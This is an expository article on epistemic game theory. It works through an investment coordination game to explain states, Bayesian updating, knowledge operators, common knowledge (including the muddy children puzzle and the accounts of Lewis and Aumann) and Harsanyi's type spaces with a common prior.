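# Type spaces, common knowledge and logical omniscience in games

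## Why players' beliefs about each other's beliefs matter

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. A firm setting a price or a general planning an attack has to guess what someone else will do, while that person is guessing about them. Game theorists and logicians have two standard ways to describe these mutual guesses. A type space gives each player a "type", a label that specifies what the player believes about the facts and about the other players' types. An accessibility relation links each possible situation to the situations that a player in it cannot rule out. Theorists can use either one to define common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Both also make players logically omniscient, meaning that they know everything that follows logically from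 what they know, which is not true of any real person.

In *Global games*, Morris and Shin name currency attacks, bank runs and liquidity crises as cases in which a decision-maker has to consider what others believe, because those beliefs drive what the others do. A much smaller example shows how this happens.

### The investment game

Ann and Bob must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to invest in a joint project. Even a good project fails unless both players invest. A player who invests gets 1 if the project is good and the other player also invests, and −2 otherwise. A player who stays out gets 0.

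| | Project good, Bob invests | Project good, Bob stays out | Project bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann invests | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Ann stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that Ann gives to "the project is good and Bob invests". Investing brings her 1 with probability q and −2 with probability 1 − q, so her expected payoff is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2. She should invest if q is above 2/3 and stay out if it is below, and at 2/3 she is indifferent. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyse the same game as a story about two generals who must attack together or not at all. If a failed attack loses M, the threshold is M/(M + 1), so raising the loss from 2 to 9 would raise the threshold from 2/3 to 9/10.

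The probability q is the chance that the project is good and Bob invests, and Ann cannot work it out from the probabilities she gives to each event separately. Suppose she gives each a probability of 0.8. If she thinks Bob will invest exactly when the project is good, q is 0.8 and investing earns her 0.4 on average. If she thinks his choice is independent of the project's quality, q is 0.64 and she loses 0.08 on average. If she thinks he is as likely to invest in a bad project as these figures allow, q is 0.6 and she loses 0.2 on average. She therefore needs a view of how Bob's choice depends on the project's quality, and so of what Bob has found out. Bob applies the same 2/3 test to her, so his choice depends on what he thinks she has found out and what he thinks she expects of him.

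### Players, strategies and equilibrium

The people who choose are the *players*, and the options they choose between, here investing and staying out, are their *actions*. A *strategy* is a plan that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have to choose. For example, one strategy for Ann is to invest if the engineer's report is favourable and stay out otherwise. If she learns nothing before choosing, her strategy is just an action. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome. The 2/3 test averages payoffs, so the numbers must also measure the player's preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the conditions under which such numbers exist (Osborne, 2005, *Strategic and extensive games*).

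A *best reply* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. If the project is good, Ann's best reply to investing is to invest, and her best reply to staying out is to stay out. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone's strategy is a best reply to the others'. When the project is bad, the only equilibrium is for both to stay out. When it is good and this is common knowledge, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out. In a third equilibrium, each invests with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between investing and staying out. Both players prefer the equilibrium in which both invest, but neither wants to invest alone.

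A player in a Nash equilibrium chooses the best action given a correct belief about what the others will do. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, derives this belief from experience, assuming that each player has played the game many times against changing opponents and has learned how a typical opponent behaves. Ann and Bob have only one project and no such experience, so they have to form their expectations by reasoning about each other, which requires a description of what each of them knows.

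### States, events and probabilities

Suppose that Ann reads an engineer's report that settles whether the project is good. If the report is favourable she posts a copy to Bob, but the post sometimes loses letters, and Bob has no way to confirm receipt. If it is unfavourable she posts nothing. Three situations are possible:

| State | Project | Bob's position | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | has the copy | 1/2 |
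| 2 | good | no copy: the post lost it | 1/4 |
| 3 | bad | no copy: Ann sent none | 1/4 |

A *state of nature* fully describes the facts that fix the payoffs, but not what anyone believes. There are two here, "good" and "bad". A *state of the world* also describes every player's knowledge and beliefs. The glossary of *Bayesian Games*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, draws much the same distinction. The table lists three states of the world because the project is good in both states 1 and 2, but what Bob has learned differs between them. An *event* is a set of states, and it occurs when the true state is in the set. "The project is good" is the event consisting of states 1 and 2.

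The probabilities in the last column are the players' *priors*, their beliefs before either of them learns anything. A *posterior* is a belief after learning something. *Bayes' rule* gives the posterior probability of A given B as the prior probability of A and B together, divided by the prior probability of B. Osborne illustrates the rule with these same three priors. When Ann reads a favourable report, she can rule out state 3. States 1 and 2 had a combined probability of 3/4, so state 1 now has probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 and state 2 has 1/3. If Bob receives no copy, he can rule out state 1. The other two states were equally likely, so his probability that the project is good falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

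Without a copy, Bob thinks the project has only a 1/2 chance of being good. This is below the threshold of 2/3, so he stays out whatever he expects Ann to do. Ann therefore knows that he will join her in state 1 at most, and after a favourable report she gives that state probability 2/3, which is exactly the threshold.

If the postal service is slightly worse, Ann stays out. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so that the project is as likely to be good as before. Ann's posterior for state 1 is now 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Investing would lose her 0.2 on average even if Bob were certain to invest on receiving the copy, so she doesn't invest. Bob can follow this calculation, so he stays out too, even when he has received the copy. In state 1 both players know that the project is good, and Bob knows that Ann knows it. They still forgo a payoff of 1 each, because Ann is unsure whether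 Bob knows, and Bob knows that she is unsure.

If the post is more reliable, so that the three states have probabilities 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, Ann's posterior for state 1 is 0.8. It is then an equilibrium for her to invest after a favourable report and for Bob to invest after receiving the copy, though both staying out is still an equilibrium. The chance of a good project is 3/4 in all three versions, which differ only in the players' information about each other.

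### Knowledge and belief

Ann "knows" that the project is good, but she only gives probability 2/3 to Bob having the copy. Knowledge and belief differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines *knowledge* as information that is always true and that no later discovery could overturn. A player knows an event when it contains every state the player cannot rule out. A *belief* is a probability, which may be high or low, may change with new evidence, and may mislead.

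Believing something with probability 1 is still different from knowing it. For example, the table could include a fourth state in which the engineer is a fraud, the report is favourable and the project is bad. Bob gives this state probability 0, but nothing in his letter rules it out. When he opens the letter, he believes with probability 1 that the project is good, but he does not know it. In the fourth state, his belief is false, and he loses 2 if he invests.

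Knowledge in this strict sense sets a high standard. Morris and Shin point out that people who learn from fallible sources may have good evidence for a claim but usually lack a guarantee that it is true. Probabilities describe such players more realistically than knowledge does.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi set out the difficulty that all this creates. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, considered two players who do not know each other's payoffs. What one player thinks about the other's payoffs he called a first-order expectation. What that player thinks about the other's first-order expectation is a second-order expectation, and what he or she thinks about the other's second-order expectation is a third-order one. The same ladder exists for beliefs about the project. In the original version of the postal story,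 after a favourable report, Ann's beliefs begin as follows:

- *First order:* she is certain that the project is good.
- *Second order:* she gives 2/3 to Bob's being certain that it is good, and 1/3 to his thinking it as likely bad as good.
- *Third order:* she gives 2/3 to Bob's being certain that she is certain that it is good. She gives 1/3 to his thinking it equally likely that she is certain it is good and that she is certain it is bad.

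When the post was poor, Bob had the copy but stayed out of the project because of his third-order belief, his belief about what Ann believed he believed.

A second-order belief has to assign probabilities to combinations of the facts and the other player's belief. If Ann had only separate probabilities that the project is good and that Bob is confident, she could not work out how likely it is that both are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, to judge whether Bob is choosing rationally, Ann needs to know which choice he makes under each belief he might hold.

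Harsanyi's example was price competition between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs and financial resources, or how much the other knows about its own. In a game with n players, each must form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. With ten firms, that is 9 and 81. Even with only two players, the orders continue without limit. Harsanyi blamed this apparent "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the theory's slow progress up to his time.

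### Incomplete and imperfect information

Harsanyi was writing about games of *incomplete information*, in which some player does not know the rules, in particular the payoffs. He warned against confusing these with games of *imperfect information*, in which some player has not seen an earlier move by another player or by chance. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because players know what each hand is worth but cannot see the other hands. In the investment game, Bob's information is incomplete if he does not know whether the project is good. It is imperfect in any case, since he must choose without seeing Ann's choice.

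The second gap can matter without the first. Suppose it is common knowledge that the project is good. If Ann and Bob choose at the same time, both staying out is an equilibrium. If Ann moves first and Bob sees her invest, he will invest too, because that gives him 1 instead of 0. Ann can foresee this, so she invests.

Players may be unsure of the physical results of their actions, of each other's tastes, or of which actions the others have available. Harsanyi argued that all these forms of ignorance about the rules reduce to ignorance about payoffs. For example, Ann may be unsure whether Bob can raise the money to invest. A theorist can let Bob invest in every case but give him a ruinous payoff for investing when he lacks the funds. This turns Ann's doubt about his means into a doubt about his payoffs, and her predictions of his behaviour do not change. To deal with the regress, Harsanyi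 then turned incomplete information into imperfect information by treating the unknown facts as a chance move that each player sees only in part. The postal story already has this form, with chance picking one of the three states.

That story was easy to tell because it had only three states. In general, a theorist must represent an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs in a form compact enough to calculate with.

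We also need a way to say that everyone knows something, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through every level, since it was not enough for Ann and Bob each to know something separately. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If a student announces it aloud, the others learn nothing new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows.

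Such descriptions also assume that players can reason from their information. Bob stayed out because he could work out Ann's posterior, compare it with 2/3 and predict her choice. Morris and Shin write of players who are "logically competent", able to draw the deductions that their information allows. The usual definition of knowledge involves the stronger assumption that players have already drawn all of these deductions.

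## Knowledge as the states a player cannot rule out, and common knowledge

A player knows an event when it contains every state the player cannot rule out. An *accessibility relation* links each state to its *accessible* states, the ones the player cannot rule out with the information he or she has there. The fewer states are accessible, the more the player knows.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin et al., 1995) illustrates this view of knowledge with poker. At the start, a player cannot rule out any deal that fits her own hand. She rules out some of these deals as she learns more during play. She knows that an opponent holds the ace of spades if he holds it in every remaining deal.

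### Three states

To see what this definition can express, suppose the players in the postal story swap roles, so that the engineer reports to Bob, who posts a copy of any favourable report to Ann. Let p be the event that the project is good.

| State | Project | The letter | Bob cannot rule out | Ann cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | good | reached Ann | w1, w2 | w1 |
| w2 | good | lost in the post | w1, w2 | w2, w3 |
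| w3 | bad | never sent | w3 | w2, w3 |

The event p consists of w1 and w2. Bob knows p at both of these states because he can rule out w3 at each. Ann knows p only at w1, since at w2 she has no letter and cannot rule out w3. A *knowledge operator*, written K, turns an event into the event that a player knows it. Here, K_Bob(p) = {w1, w2} and K_Ann(p) = {w1}.

The result is again an event, so the operator can act on it a second time. Applying Bob's operator to {w1}, the event that Ann knows p, gives the states where Bob knows that Ann knows p. At w1 he cannot rule out w2, which lies outside {w1}, so he does not know it at any state. At w1, then, both players know that the project is good, but Bob does not know that Ann knows. Ann does know that Bob knows, because at w1 she can rule out every other state.

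The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses a model of the same shape to show why a theorist needs several states with the same facts. The project is good at both w1 and w2, but the theorist cannot delete w1 and put the players at w2, because Ann would then no longer know that the project is good. The model also needs w3, even though neither player thinks it possible when the true state is w1, because Bob thinks that Ann may have no letter, and without one she could not rule out w3. Describing more levels of knowledge about knowledge may require more states, and no fixed finite number is enough for all levels.

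### What the links imply about knowledge

Each property of an accessibility relation corresponds to a principle about knowledge or belief:

| Property of the relation | Principle |
|---|---|
| *Reflexive:* every state is accessible from itself | *Truth:* whatever a player knows is true |
| *Transitive:* if t is accessible from s, and u from t, then u is accessible from s | *Positive introspection:* a player who knows something knows that she knows it |
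| *Euclidean:* if t and u are both accessible from s, then u is accessible from t | *Negative introspection:* a player who does not know something knows that she does not know it |
| *Symmetric:* if t is accessible from s, then s is accessible from t | If something is true, the player knows that she cannot rule it out |
| *Serial:* at least one state is accessible from every state | *Consistency:* a player never believes a contradiction |

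A principle holds for every event in a model if and only if the relation has the property beside it. For the "if" direction, suppose Ann knows an event at s. If the relation is reflexive, s is one of the states she cannot rule out, so the event occurs at s and what she knows is true. If the relation is transitive, take any state t accessible from s. Every state accessible from t is also accessible from s and so lies in the event, which means Ann knows the event at t too. Since this holds at every such t, she knows at s that she knows the event.

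For negative introspection, suppose that the accessibility relation is symmetric and transitive and that Ann does not know the event at s. Then some state u accessible from s lies outside the event. Let t be any state accessible from s. By symmetry, s is accessible from t, so by transitivity u is too. Ann therefore does not know the event at t. Since t was arbitrary, she knows at s that she does not know the event.

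A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive divides the states into cells, and a player cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. This division is called a *partition*. In the example, Bob's cells are {w1, w2} and {w3}, and Ann's are {w1} and {w2, w3}. Game theorists usually start from the partition and say that a player knows an event when the cell containing the true state lies inside that event. Fagin and colleagues show that the two descriptions give the same knowledge. They also explain that partitions are so common because the relation has all three properties if a state is accessible whenever the player would have the same information there. For example, Ann cannot tell apart two states if she has a letter in both or in neither.

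Players in these models are logically omniscient whatever properties the relation has, and a later section examines why.

### Belief

Beliefs can be false, so models of belief do not require the relation to be reflexive. They usually keep the transitive and Euclidean properties, so that players know what they do and do not believe, and add the serial property, so that players' beliefs never contradict each other. Logicians call this system KD45, and they call the partition system for knowledge S5.

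The fraudulent engineer from the first section shows how belief and knowledge differ. Let w4 be the state in which the letter reaches Ann although the project is bad. Her belief relation links w4 to w1 but not to itself, because she gives w4 probability 0. Her knowledge relation puts w1 and w4 in the same cell, because the letter is the same in both.

A model that allows false beliefs must drop symmetry as well as reflexivity if its accessibility relation is serial and transitive. In a serial relation, every state s has some accessible state t. If the relation is also symmetric, s is accessible from t, and if it is transitive as well, s is accessible from itself. The relation is then reflexive, so no belief can be false.

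### Objections to the introspection principles

Philosophers generally accept that whatever a person knows is true, but many reject one or both introspection principles. Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded this approach to knowledge, rejected negative introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the accessible states to be those in which a person knows at least as much as she does now. A state in which she has learned something more is then accessible from the present one, but the present one is not accessible from it, so the relation is not symmetric.

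A careless Ann has a relation of this kind. Suppose that when no letter arrives, she does not consider what its absence means. With the letter she can rule out everything except w1, but without it she cannot rule out any of w1, w2 and w3. At w2 she does not know that the project is good, nor does she know that she doesn't know it, because she has not ruled out w1, where she would know. She could rule out w1 by reflecting that she would have a letter if one had come. Negative introspection amounts to assuming that she always draws this inference. Fagin and colleagues describe a husband who has forgotten where his wife said she was going. He thinks she may have said she was visiting her brother, though he would have remembered that, since she and her brother had just quarrelled. He could rule it out if he thought about it, but people do not always do so.

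Negative introspection also causes a problem in models that contain both knowledge and belief. Suppose that players believe whatever they know, that their beliefs are consistent, and that a player who believes something also believes that she knows it. If Ann believes that the project is good, she then believes that she knows it. If she did not know it, then by negative introspection she would know that she did not, and so would believe that she did not, which would contradict her other belief. She must therefore know it, so belief is no longer different from knowledge. Giving up any one of the four assumptions prevents this. In the fraud example, the assumption that a believer believes she knows fails. Ann is certain at w1 that the project is good, but she can see that her letter does not prove it.

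Timothy Williamson objects to positive introspection because observation is inexact. Suppose the project is a mine, which is good if it holds at least 10 tonnes of ore. Ann judges the amount by eye and cannot tell any whole number of tonnes from the next one up or down. If the mine holds 11 tonnes, she cannot rule out 10, 11 or 12, so she knows that it is good. If it held 10, she could not rule out 9, so she would not know that it is good. At 11 tonnes, therefore, she knows that the mine is good but does not know that she knows. At 12 tonnes she knows that she knows, and each further level of knowledge about her own knowledge requires another tonne.

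Anyone who accepts this argument must also reject negative introspection, because a relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is always transitive. In the mine example, when there are 10 tonnes, Ann does not know that the mine is good. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she cannot rule out 11 tonnes, and with 11 tonnes she would know that the mine is good. It is consistent to keep positive introspection and reject only negative introspection, as Hintikka did. He argued that someone who claims to know a fact commits herself to still knowing it whatever she learns later. She would then still know the fact in every state accessible to her.

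Game theorists usually keep both principles, because they use "knowledge" for what follows from a player's information, whether or not the player has thought it through. Fagin and colleagues deny that there is one true notion of knowledge and choose the principles that suit the application. A theorist of ideal players would want a player to notice that no letter came and to infer what this means. In the mine example, the theorist can make Ann's visual impression part of the state. If she always knows exactly which impression she has, the states with the same impression form a cell, and these cells again partition the states. Williamson's objection still applies if she cannot identify her impression exactly, and a vague sense that there are about 11 tonnes is hard to identify exactly.

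### Three definitions of common knowledge

We can compare the definitions of common knowledge by adding a state w0 to the postal story. At w0, the engineer reads a favourable report aloud to Ann and Bob in the same room, and neither considers any other state possible. At both w0 and w1, Ann and Bob know that the project is good, but this is common knowledge only at w0.

The most direct definition of common knowledge is an endless list in which everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. Let E(p) be the event that Ann and Bob both know p. The event p now consists of w0, w1 and w2. Both players know p at w0 and w1, so E(p) = {w0, w1}. At w1 Bob cannot rule out w2, which is outside E(p), so he does not know E(p) there, and E(E(p)) = {w0}. Applying E again always gives {w0}. An event is *common knowledge* at a state if the state remains in the set however many times E is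 applied, so p is common knowledge at w0.

Following links gives the same answer. A state is *reachable* from another if a chain of links, belonging to any of the players, leads to it. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains every state reachable from there. One of Bob's links leads from w1 to w2, and one of Ann's leads from w2 to w3, where the project is bad, so it is not common knowledge at w1 that the project is good. No link leads from w0 to any other state, so every event that holds at w0 is common knowledge there.

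This definition agrees with the endless list because each "everyone knows" adds one link. Everyone knows p at a state if p holds at every state one link away, and everyone knows that everyone knows p if p holds at every state two links away. The whole list holds if p holds at every state reachable by a chain of any length.

When the players have partitions, common knowledge is easy to calculate with the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 version. It uses the *finest common coarsening* of the partitions, which is the partition with the smallest cells that does not split any player's cell. Bob's cells are {w0}, {w1, w2} and {w3}, and Ann's are {w0}, {w1} and {w2, w3}. Since w1 and w2 must stay together, as must w2 and w3, the coarsening has the cells {w0} and {w1, w2, w3}. Each cell contains exactly the states reachable from any of its members. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains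 the whole cell containing that state. Aumann used this to prove that players with a common prior cannot agree to disagree, which a later section explains.

A third definition uses events that everyone knows whenever they occur. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains an event of this kind that occurs there. The event {w0} is of this kind, since both players know it when it occurs. No event of this kind both contains w1 and consists only of states where the project is good. It would have to include w2, because otherwise Bob would not know it at w1, and then w3, because otherwise Ann would not know it at w2. The project is not good at w3.

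This definition is also equivalent to the one based on reachability. If everyone knows an event whenever it occurs, no player's link leads out of it, so every state reachable from a state in the event is also in it. Conversely, the set of states reachable from a given state is an event that everyone knows whenever it occurs.

### Where the definitions come apart

The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested in 1977 that common knowledge is circular. Here, Ann and Bob are in a situation in which they have heard the report and know that they are in this situation. The logician Jon Barwise made the idea precise by defining common knowledge of p as an event X that occurs exactly when everyone knows both p and X. That is, X = E(p ∩ X), where p ∩ X is the event that both occur. Such an X is a *fixed point*, because replacing X with E(p ∩ X) gives the same event. The empty event, which never occurs,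 is always a fixed point in a partition model, since no player knows a falsehood. Barwise therefore took the largest fixed point, which in the example is {w0}.

In a partition model, defining common knowledge as the largest fixed point or as the infinite list always gives the same event. The proof relies on the principle that a player who knows each item on an infinite list also knows that all of them hold. Any accessibility relation guarantees this, because if the accessible states lie in each of the events, they lie in all of them. Under a weaker account of knowledge, a player could know each level on the list without knowing that all the levels hold.

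The fixed point always implies the whole list, but Barwise gave examples in which the list holds and the fixed point does not. Later authors proved that the list and the fixed point are equivalent under the usual principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aviad Heifetz showed in 1999 that the fixed point implies every level, including levels beyond all the finite ones, though no collection of levels implies the fixed point. In the abstract logic where this happens, players cannot combine what they know as they can in models with accessibility relations.

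### What an announcement adds

The muddy children puzzle is the best-known example of an announcement that is useful even though everyone already knows its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces, and traces the puzzle to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, who published a version in 1953.

Clara, David and Emma have been playing, and Clara and David have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not his or her own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows whether his or her own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. The first time, they all say no. The second time, Clara and David say yes.

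Each state is three digits, for Clara, David and Emma in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. There are eight states, and the true one is 110. A child cannot tell apart two states that differ only in that child's own digit. Fagin and colleagues picture the states as the corners of a cube, with each edge joining two states that one child cannot tell apart.

Before the father speaks, every child can see a muddy forehead, so everyone knows that at least one child is muddy. But Clara cannot rule out the state 010, in which she is clean. In that state, David would see two clean foreheads and could not rule out 000, in which no one is muddy. So Clara does not know that David knows that someone is muddy.

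| Stage | States that remain | Clara cannot rule out | Emma cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | all eight | 110, 010 | 110, 111 |
| After he speaks | all except 000 | 110, 010 | 110, 111 |
| After everyone says no | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After Clara and David say yes | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The announcement eliminates 000, which none of the children thought possible. Clara still considers the same states possible, but she can now learn something from David's answer. If she were clean, David would see two clean foreheads, conclude from the announcement that he was muddy, and say yes. When he says no, she learns that she is muddy, and David learns the same about himself from her answer. Emma sees two muddy foreheads and still cannot tell whether she is muddy. When the others say yes, she works out that she is clean, because if all three were muddy,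 nobody would have known yet.

Without the announcement, David would say no even if Clara were clean, because he could not rule out 000. His answer would be the same in every state, so Clara would learn nothing from it, however many times the father asked. If k children are muddy, then before the announcement "someone is muddy" stays true when "everyone knows that" is put in front of it up to k − 1 times, but the children need it to stay true when the phrase is added k times. The announcement makes the fact common knowledge, and the muddy children then say yes to the kth question.

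The father could not have achieved this by taking each child aside and telling them the same thing. Fagin and colleagues add that it would not help if each child had hidden a microphone on every other child. Each child would then know that everyone had been told, but not that the others knew this.

Harvey Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses a case of Greco's in which students win money if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If their professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, they have an obvious choice. If she secretly whispers it to each student, each knows the fact but thinks that nobody else does. She could also whisper to each student that she has told everyone, but that only this student knows she has. Each further whisper adds another level of knowledge, but the result still seems different from a public announcement.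 Many philosophers conclude that no finite number of levels is enough. Lederman points out that the longer whispers are also strange and hard to follow, so the difference may come from the students' confusion.

The father's announcement creates an event that everyone knows whenever it occurs. Fagin and colleagues stress that common knowledge then arises all at once rather than level by level. It also depends on much earlier common knowledge. If Clara thinks that David may not have heard their father, she can infer nothing from his "no" and cannot answer yes to the second question. The children must also take it for granted that they can all see, that nobody lies and that everyone can do the reasoning.

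### Lewis's account

The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention* (1969). Aumann reached his version independently in 1976.

Lewis wanted to explain how people with finite minds could have an endless list of attitudes. In his account, a fact A *indicates* something to a person if having reason to believe A would thereby give that person reason to believe it. Let A be the fact that the engineer read the report aloud to Ann and Bob together. Lewis's conditions for A to make it common knowledge that the project is good are as follows:

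- Ann and Bob both have reason to believe A.
- A indicates to each of them that both have reason to believe A.
- A indicates to each of them that the project is good.

They must also share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they do. The first two conditions give Ann reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe A. Since she knows that he would draw the same conclusion from A as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe the project is good. Bob can reason in the same way about her, and each can then take account of the other's reasoning, so these few conditions generate the whole list.

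The list consists of reasons to believe, which Ann and Bob have whether or not they ever think about them. In a partition model, by contrast, they know everything on the list. Lewis's version also allows for error. If the engineer was wrong, Ann and Bob still had common reason to believe the project was good. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people have in common in his sense may be false.

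Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that Lewis's and Aumann's accounts of common knowledge are radically different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a model built on states loses the relation of indicating. A partition model can represent that Ann knows the project is good whenever she knows that the engineer read the report, but not that she infers the first from the second, or the standards by which she does so. Cubitt and Sugden therefore gave up states and wrote rules for indication itself. Giacomo Sillari replied in 2005 with a model that keeps the states and adds a list of the events each player has in mind. A player in his model actually believes something only if she has reason to believe it and it is on her list.

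## Harsanyi's types

A partition describes what Ann knows, but in the investment game she has to compare a probability with 2/3. A theorist therefore needs the players' beliefs at every order. Harsanyi used the term "sequential-expectations model" for a model in which all these beliefs are written out. Aumann had shown how to define such a model rigorously, but Harsanyi thought it too cumbersome, so he proposed deriving the whole sequence of beliefs from one probability distribution.

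### Drawing the players by lot

Harsanyi analysed the first section's price competition between two firms by replacing it with a game that opens with four chance moves. Two of the moves fix the firms' costs and resources, and therefore their payoffs. The other two fix how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the outcomes of the moves that concern it, so it knows its own costs and its own information. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four moves.

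The general construction has four steps:

1. The theorist lists everything about a player that the others may not know in an *attribute vector*, which fixes both the player's payoffs and the player's beliefs. Each possible value of the vector is a *type* of that player.
2. Chance draws a vector for every player from the *basic probability distribution*, which all the players know.
3. Each player learns only his or her own vector.
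4. The players choose their actions, and their payoffs depend on the actions and on all the vectors.

If there are facts that no player has any information about, such as next year's demand, each player averages the payoffs over them.

The new game has complete but imperfect information, since the players know how the lottery works but each sees only part of the draw. A player can calculate from the basic distribution what each type of the other player believes about her, so nobody has to write out a sequence of expectations.

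The lottery need not have taken place. Harsanyi required only that each type's beliefs in the original game equal the basic distribution's probabilities conditional on that type's vector. If they do, and the original game and the lottery game have the same actions, types and payoffs, the games are *Bayes-equivalent*. He postulated that a player would choose the same way in both, because a player who maximises her expected payoff uses a subjective probability of 0.6 just as she would a known objective probability of 0.6.

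We can picture the lottery as chance picking each firm from a population of possible firms with different costs and information. The basic distribution is then the forecast of an outside observer who has all the information the firms share and none of their private information. The game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that every type could instead be a separate player, who chooses an action before a lottery decides which types play. A game between two players with two types each then becomes a four-player game. Selten's version avoids an awkward feature of the original, in which a firm seems to exist for a moment before it has any particular costs.

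A strategy in the new game assigns an action to each of the player's types. Harsanyi showed that a Nash equilibrium of this game yields what he called a Bayesian equilibrium point of the original game. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, every type of every player takes an action that maximises its expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

### Two reports on the project

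Game theorists now leave the lottery out of the definition. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi 2007) defines a *type space* as a set of types for each player and a rule that gives each type a probability distribution over the states of nature and the other players' types. Formally, the rule for player i is a function from T_i to Δ(S × T_−i), where T_i is the set of player i's types, S is the set of states of nature, T_−i is the set of the other players' types, and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X. A type's belief is partly about other players' types, but the definition isn't circular, because types are only labels and the probabilities attached to them supply all the content.

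Siniscalchi also allows players to be uncertain about different facts. In an auction, for example, each bidder may know their own value for the object but not a rival's.

Suppose now the project is good with probability 1/2, and Ann and Bob each receive a private report on it. Each report is right with probability 0.8, whether the project is good or bad, and the two reports err independently. Each player has two types, one with a good report and one with a bad report. The table shows what Ann's two types believe. Bob's beliefs are the same with the names exchanged.

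| | Project good, Bob's report good | Project good, Bob's report bad | Project bad, Bob's report good | Project bad, Bob's report bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's report good | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Ann's report bad | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

After a good report, Ann gives probability 0.8 to the project being good. If the project is good, Bob's report is also good with probability 0.8, so she gives probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the project and Bob's report both being good. The other entries are calculated the same way.

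A player with a bad report assigns probability only 0.2 to the project being good and stays out whatever the other player does. Bob will therefore invest only if his report is good. When Ann's report is good, the probability that the project is good and Bob invests is at most 0.64, which is below the 2/3 she needs, so she stays out. Even if she expected Bob to invest on a good report, her expected payoff from investing would be 3 × 0.64 − 2 = −0.08. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so in the only Bayesian equilibrium nobody invests, even when both reports are good and each player is 80 per cent sure that the project is good.

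If the reports are right with probability 0.9, the first row of the table becomes 0.81, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.09. If Bob invests after a good report, Ann expects 3 × 0.81 − 2 = 0.43 from investing after hers. After a bad report, she thinks the project is good with probability only 0.1, so she stays out. The game therefore has a Bayesian equilibrium in which each player invests after a good report and stays out after a bad one, and another in which nobody invests. Nobody can rationally invest unless the reports' accuracy is at least √(2/3), or about 0.816.

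The same table yields the players' belief hierarchies. Suppose that the accuracy is 0.8 and Ann has a good report:

- *First order:* Ann gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 to a good project.
- *Second order:* Bob gives 0.8 to a good project if his report is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Ann gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to his giving it 0.8, and 0.32 to his giving it 0.2. She also gives 0.64 to the project being good and Bob giving it 0.8.
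- *Third order:* If Bob's report is good, he gives 0.68 to Ann's giving 0.8 to a good project. If it is bad, he gives this only 0.32. Ann thinks he has the higher of these beliefs with probability 0.68 and the lower with probability 0.32.

Ann's 0.64 is more than the product of 0.8 and 0.68, which is about 0.54, because a good project makes a good report for Bob more likely. A theorist can compute beliefs of any order, since each level needs only the table and the level below. Sixteen numbers, eight for each player, therefore determine both infinite hierarchies. The next section covers the harder question of whether types can represent every possible hierarchy.

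### One distribution for all the players

All sixteen numbers come from one probability distribution. Each of Ann's types has a prior probability of 1/2, so halving the numbers in the table gives the probabilities of the eight states of the world, such as 0.32 for a good project and two good reports. Bob's beliefs lead to the same eight probabilities. Harsanyi called beliefs *consistent* when they all follow from a single distribution. Game theorists now call the distribution a *common prior*, and the assumption that one exists the *common prior assumption*.

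Harsanyi (1968) showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III* that the distribution is essentially unique if it exists. He recommended assuming consistency unless there is a special reason not to, and he also extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs.

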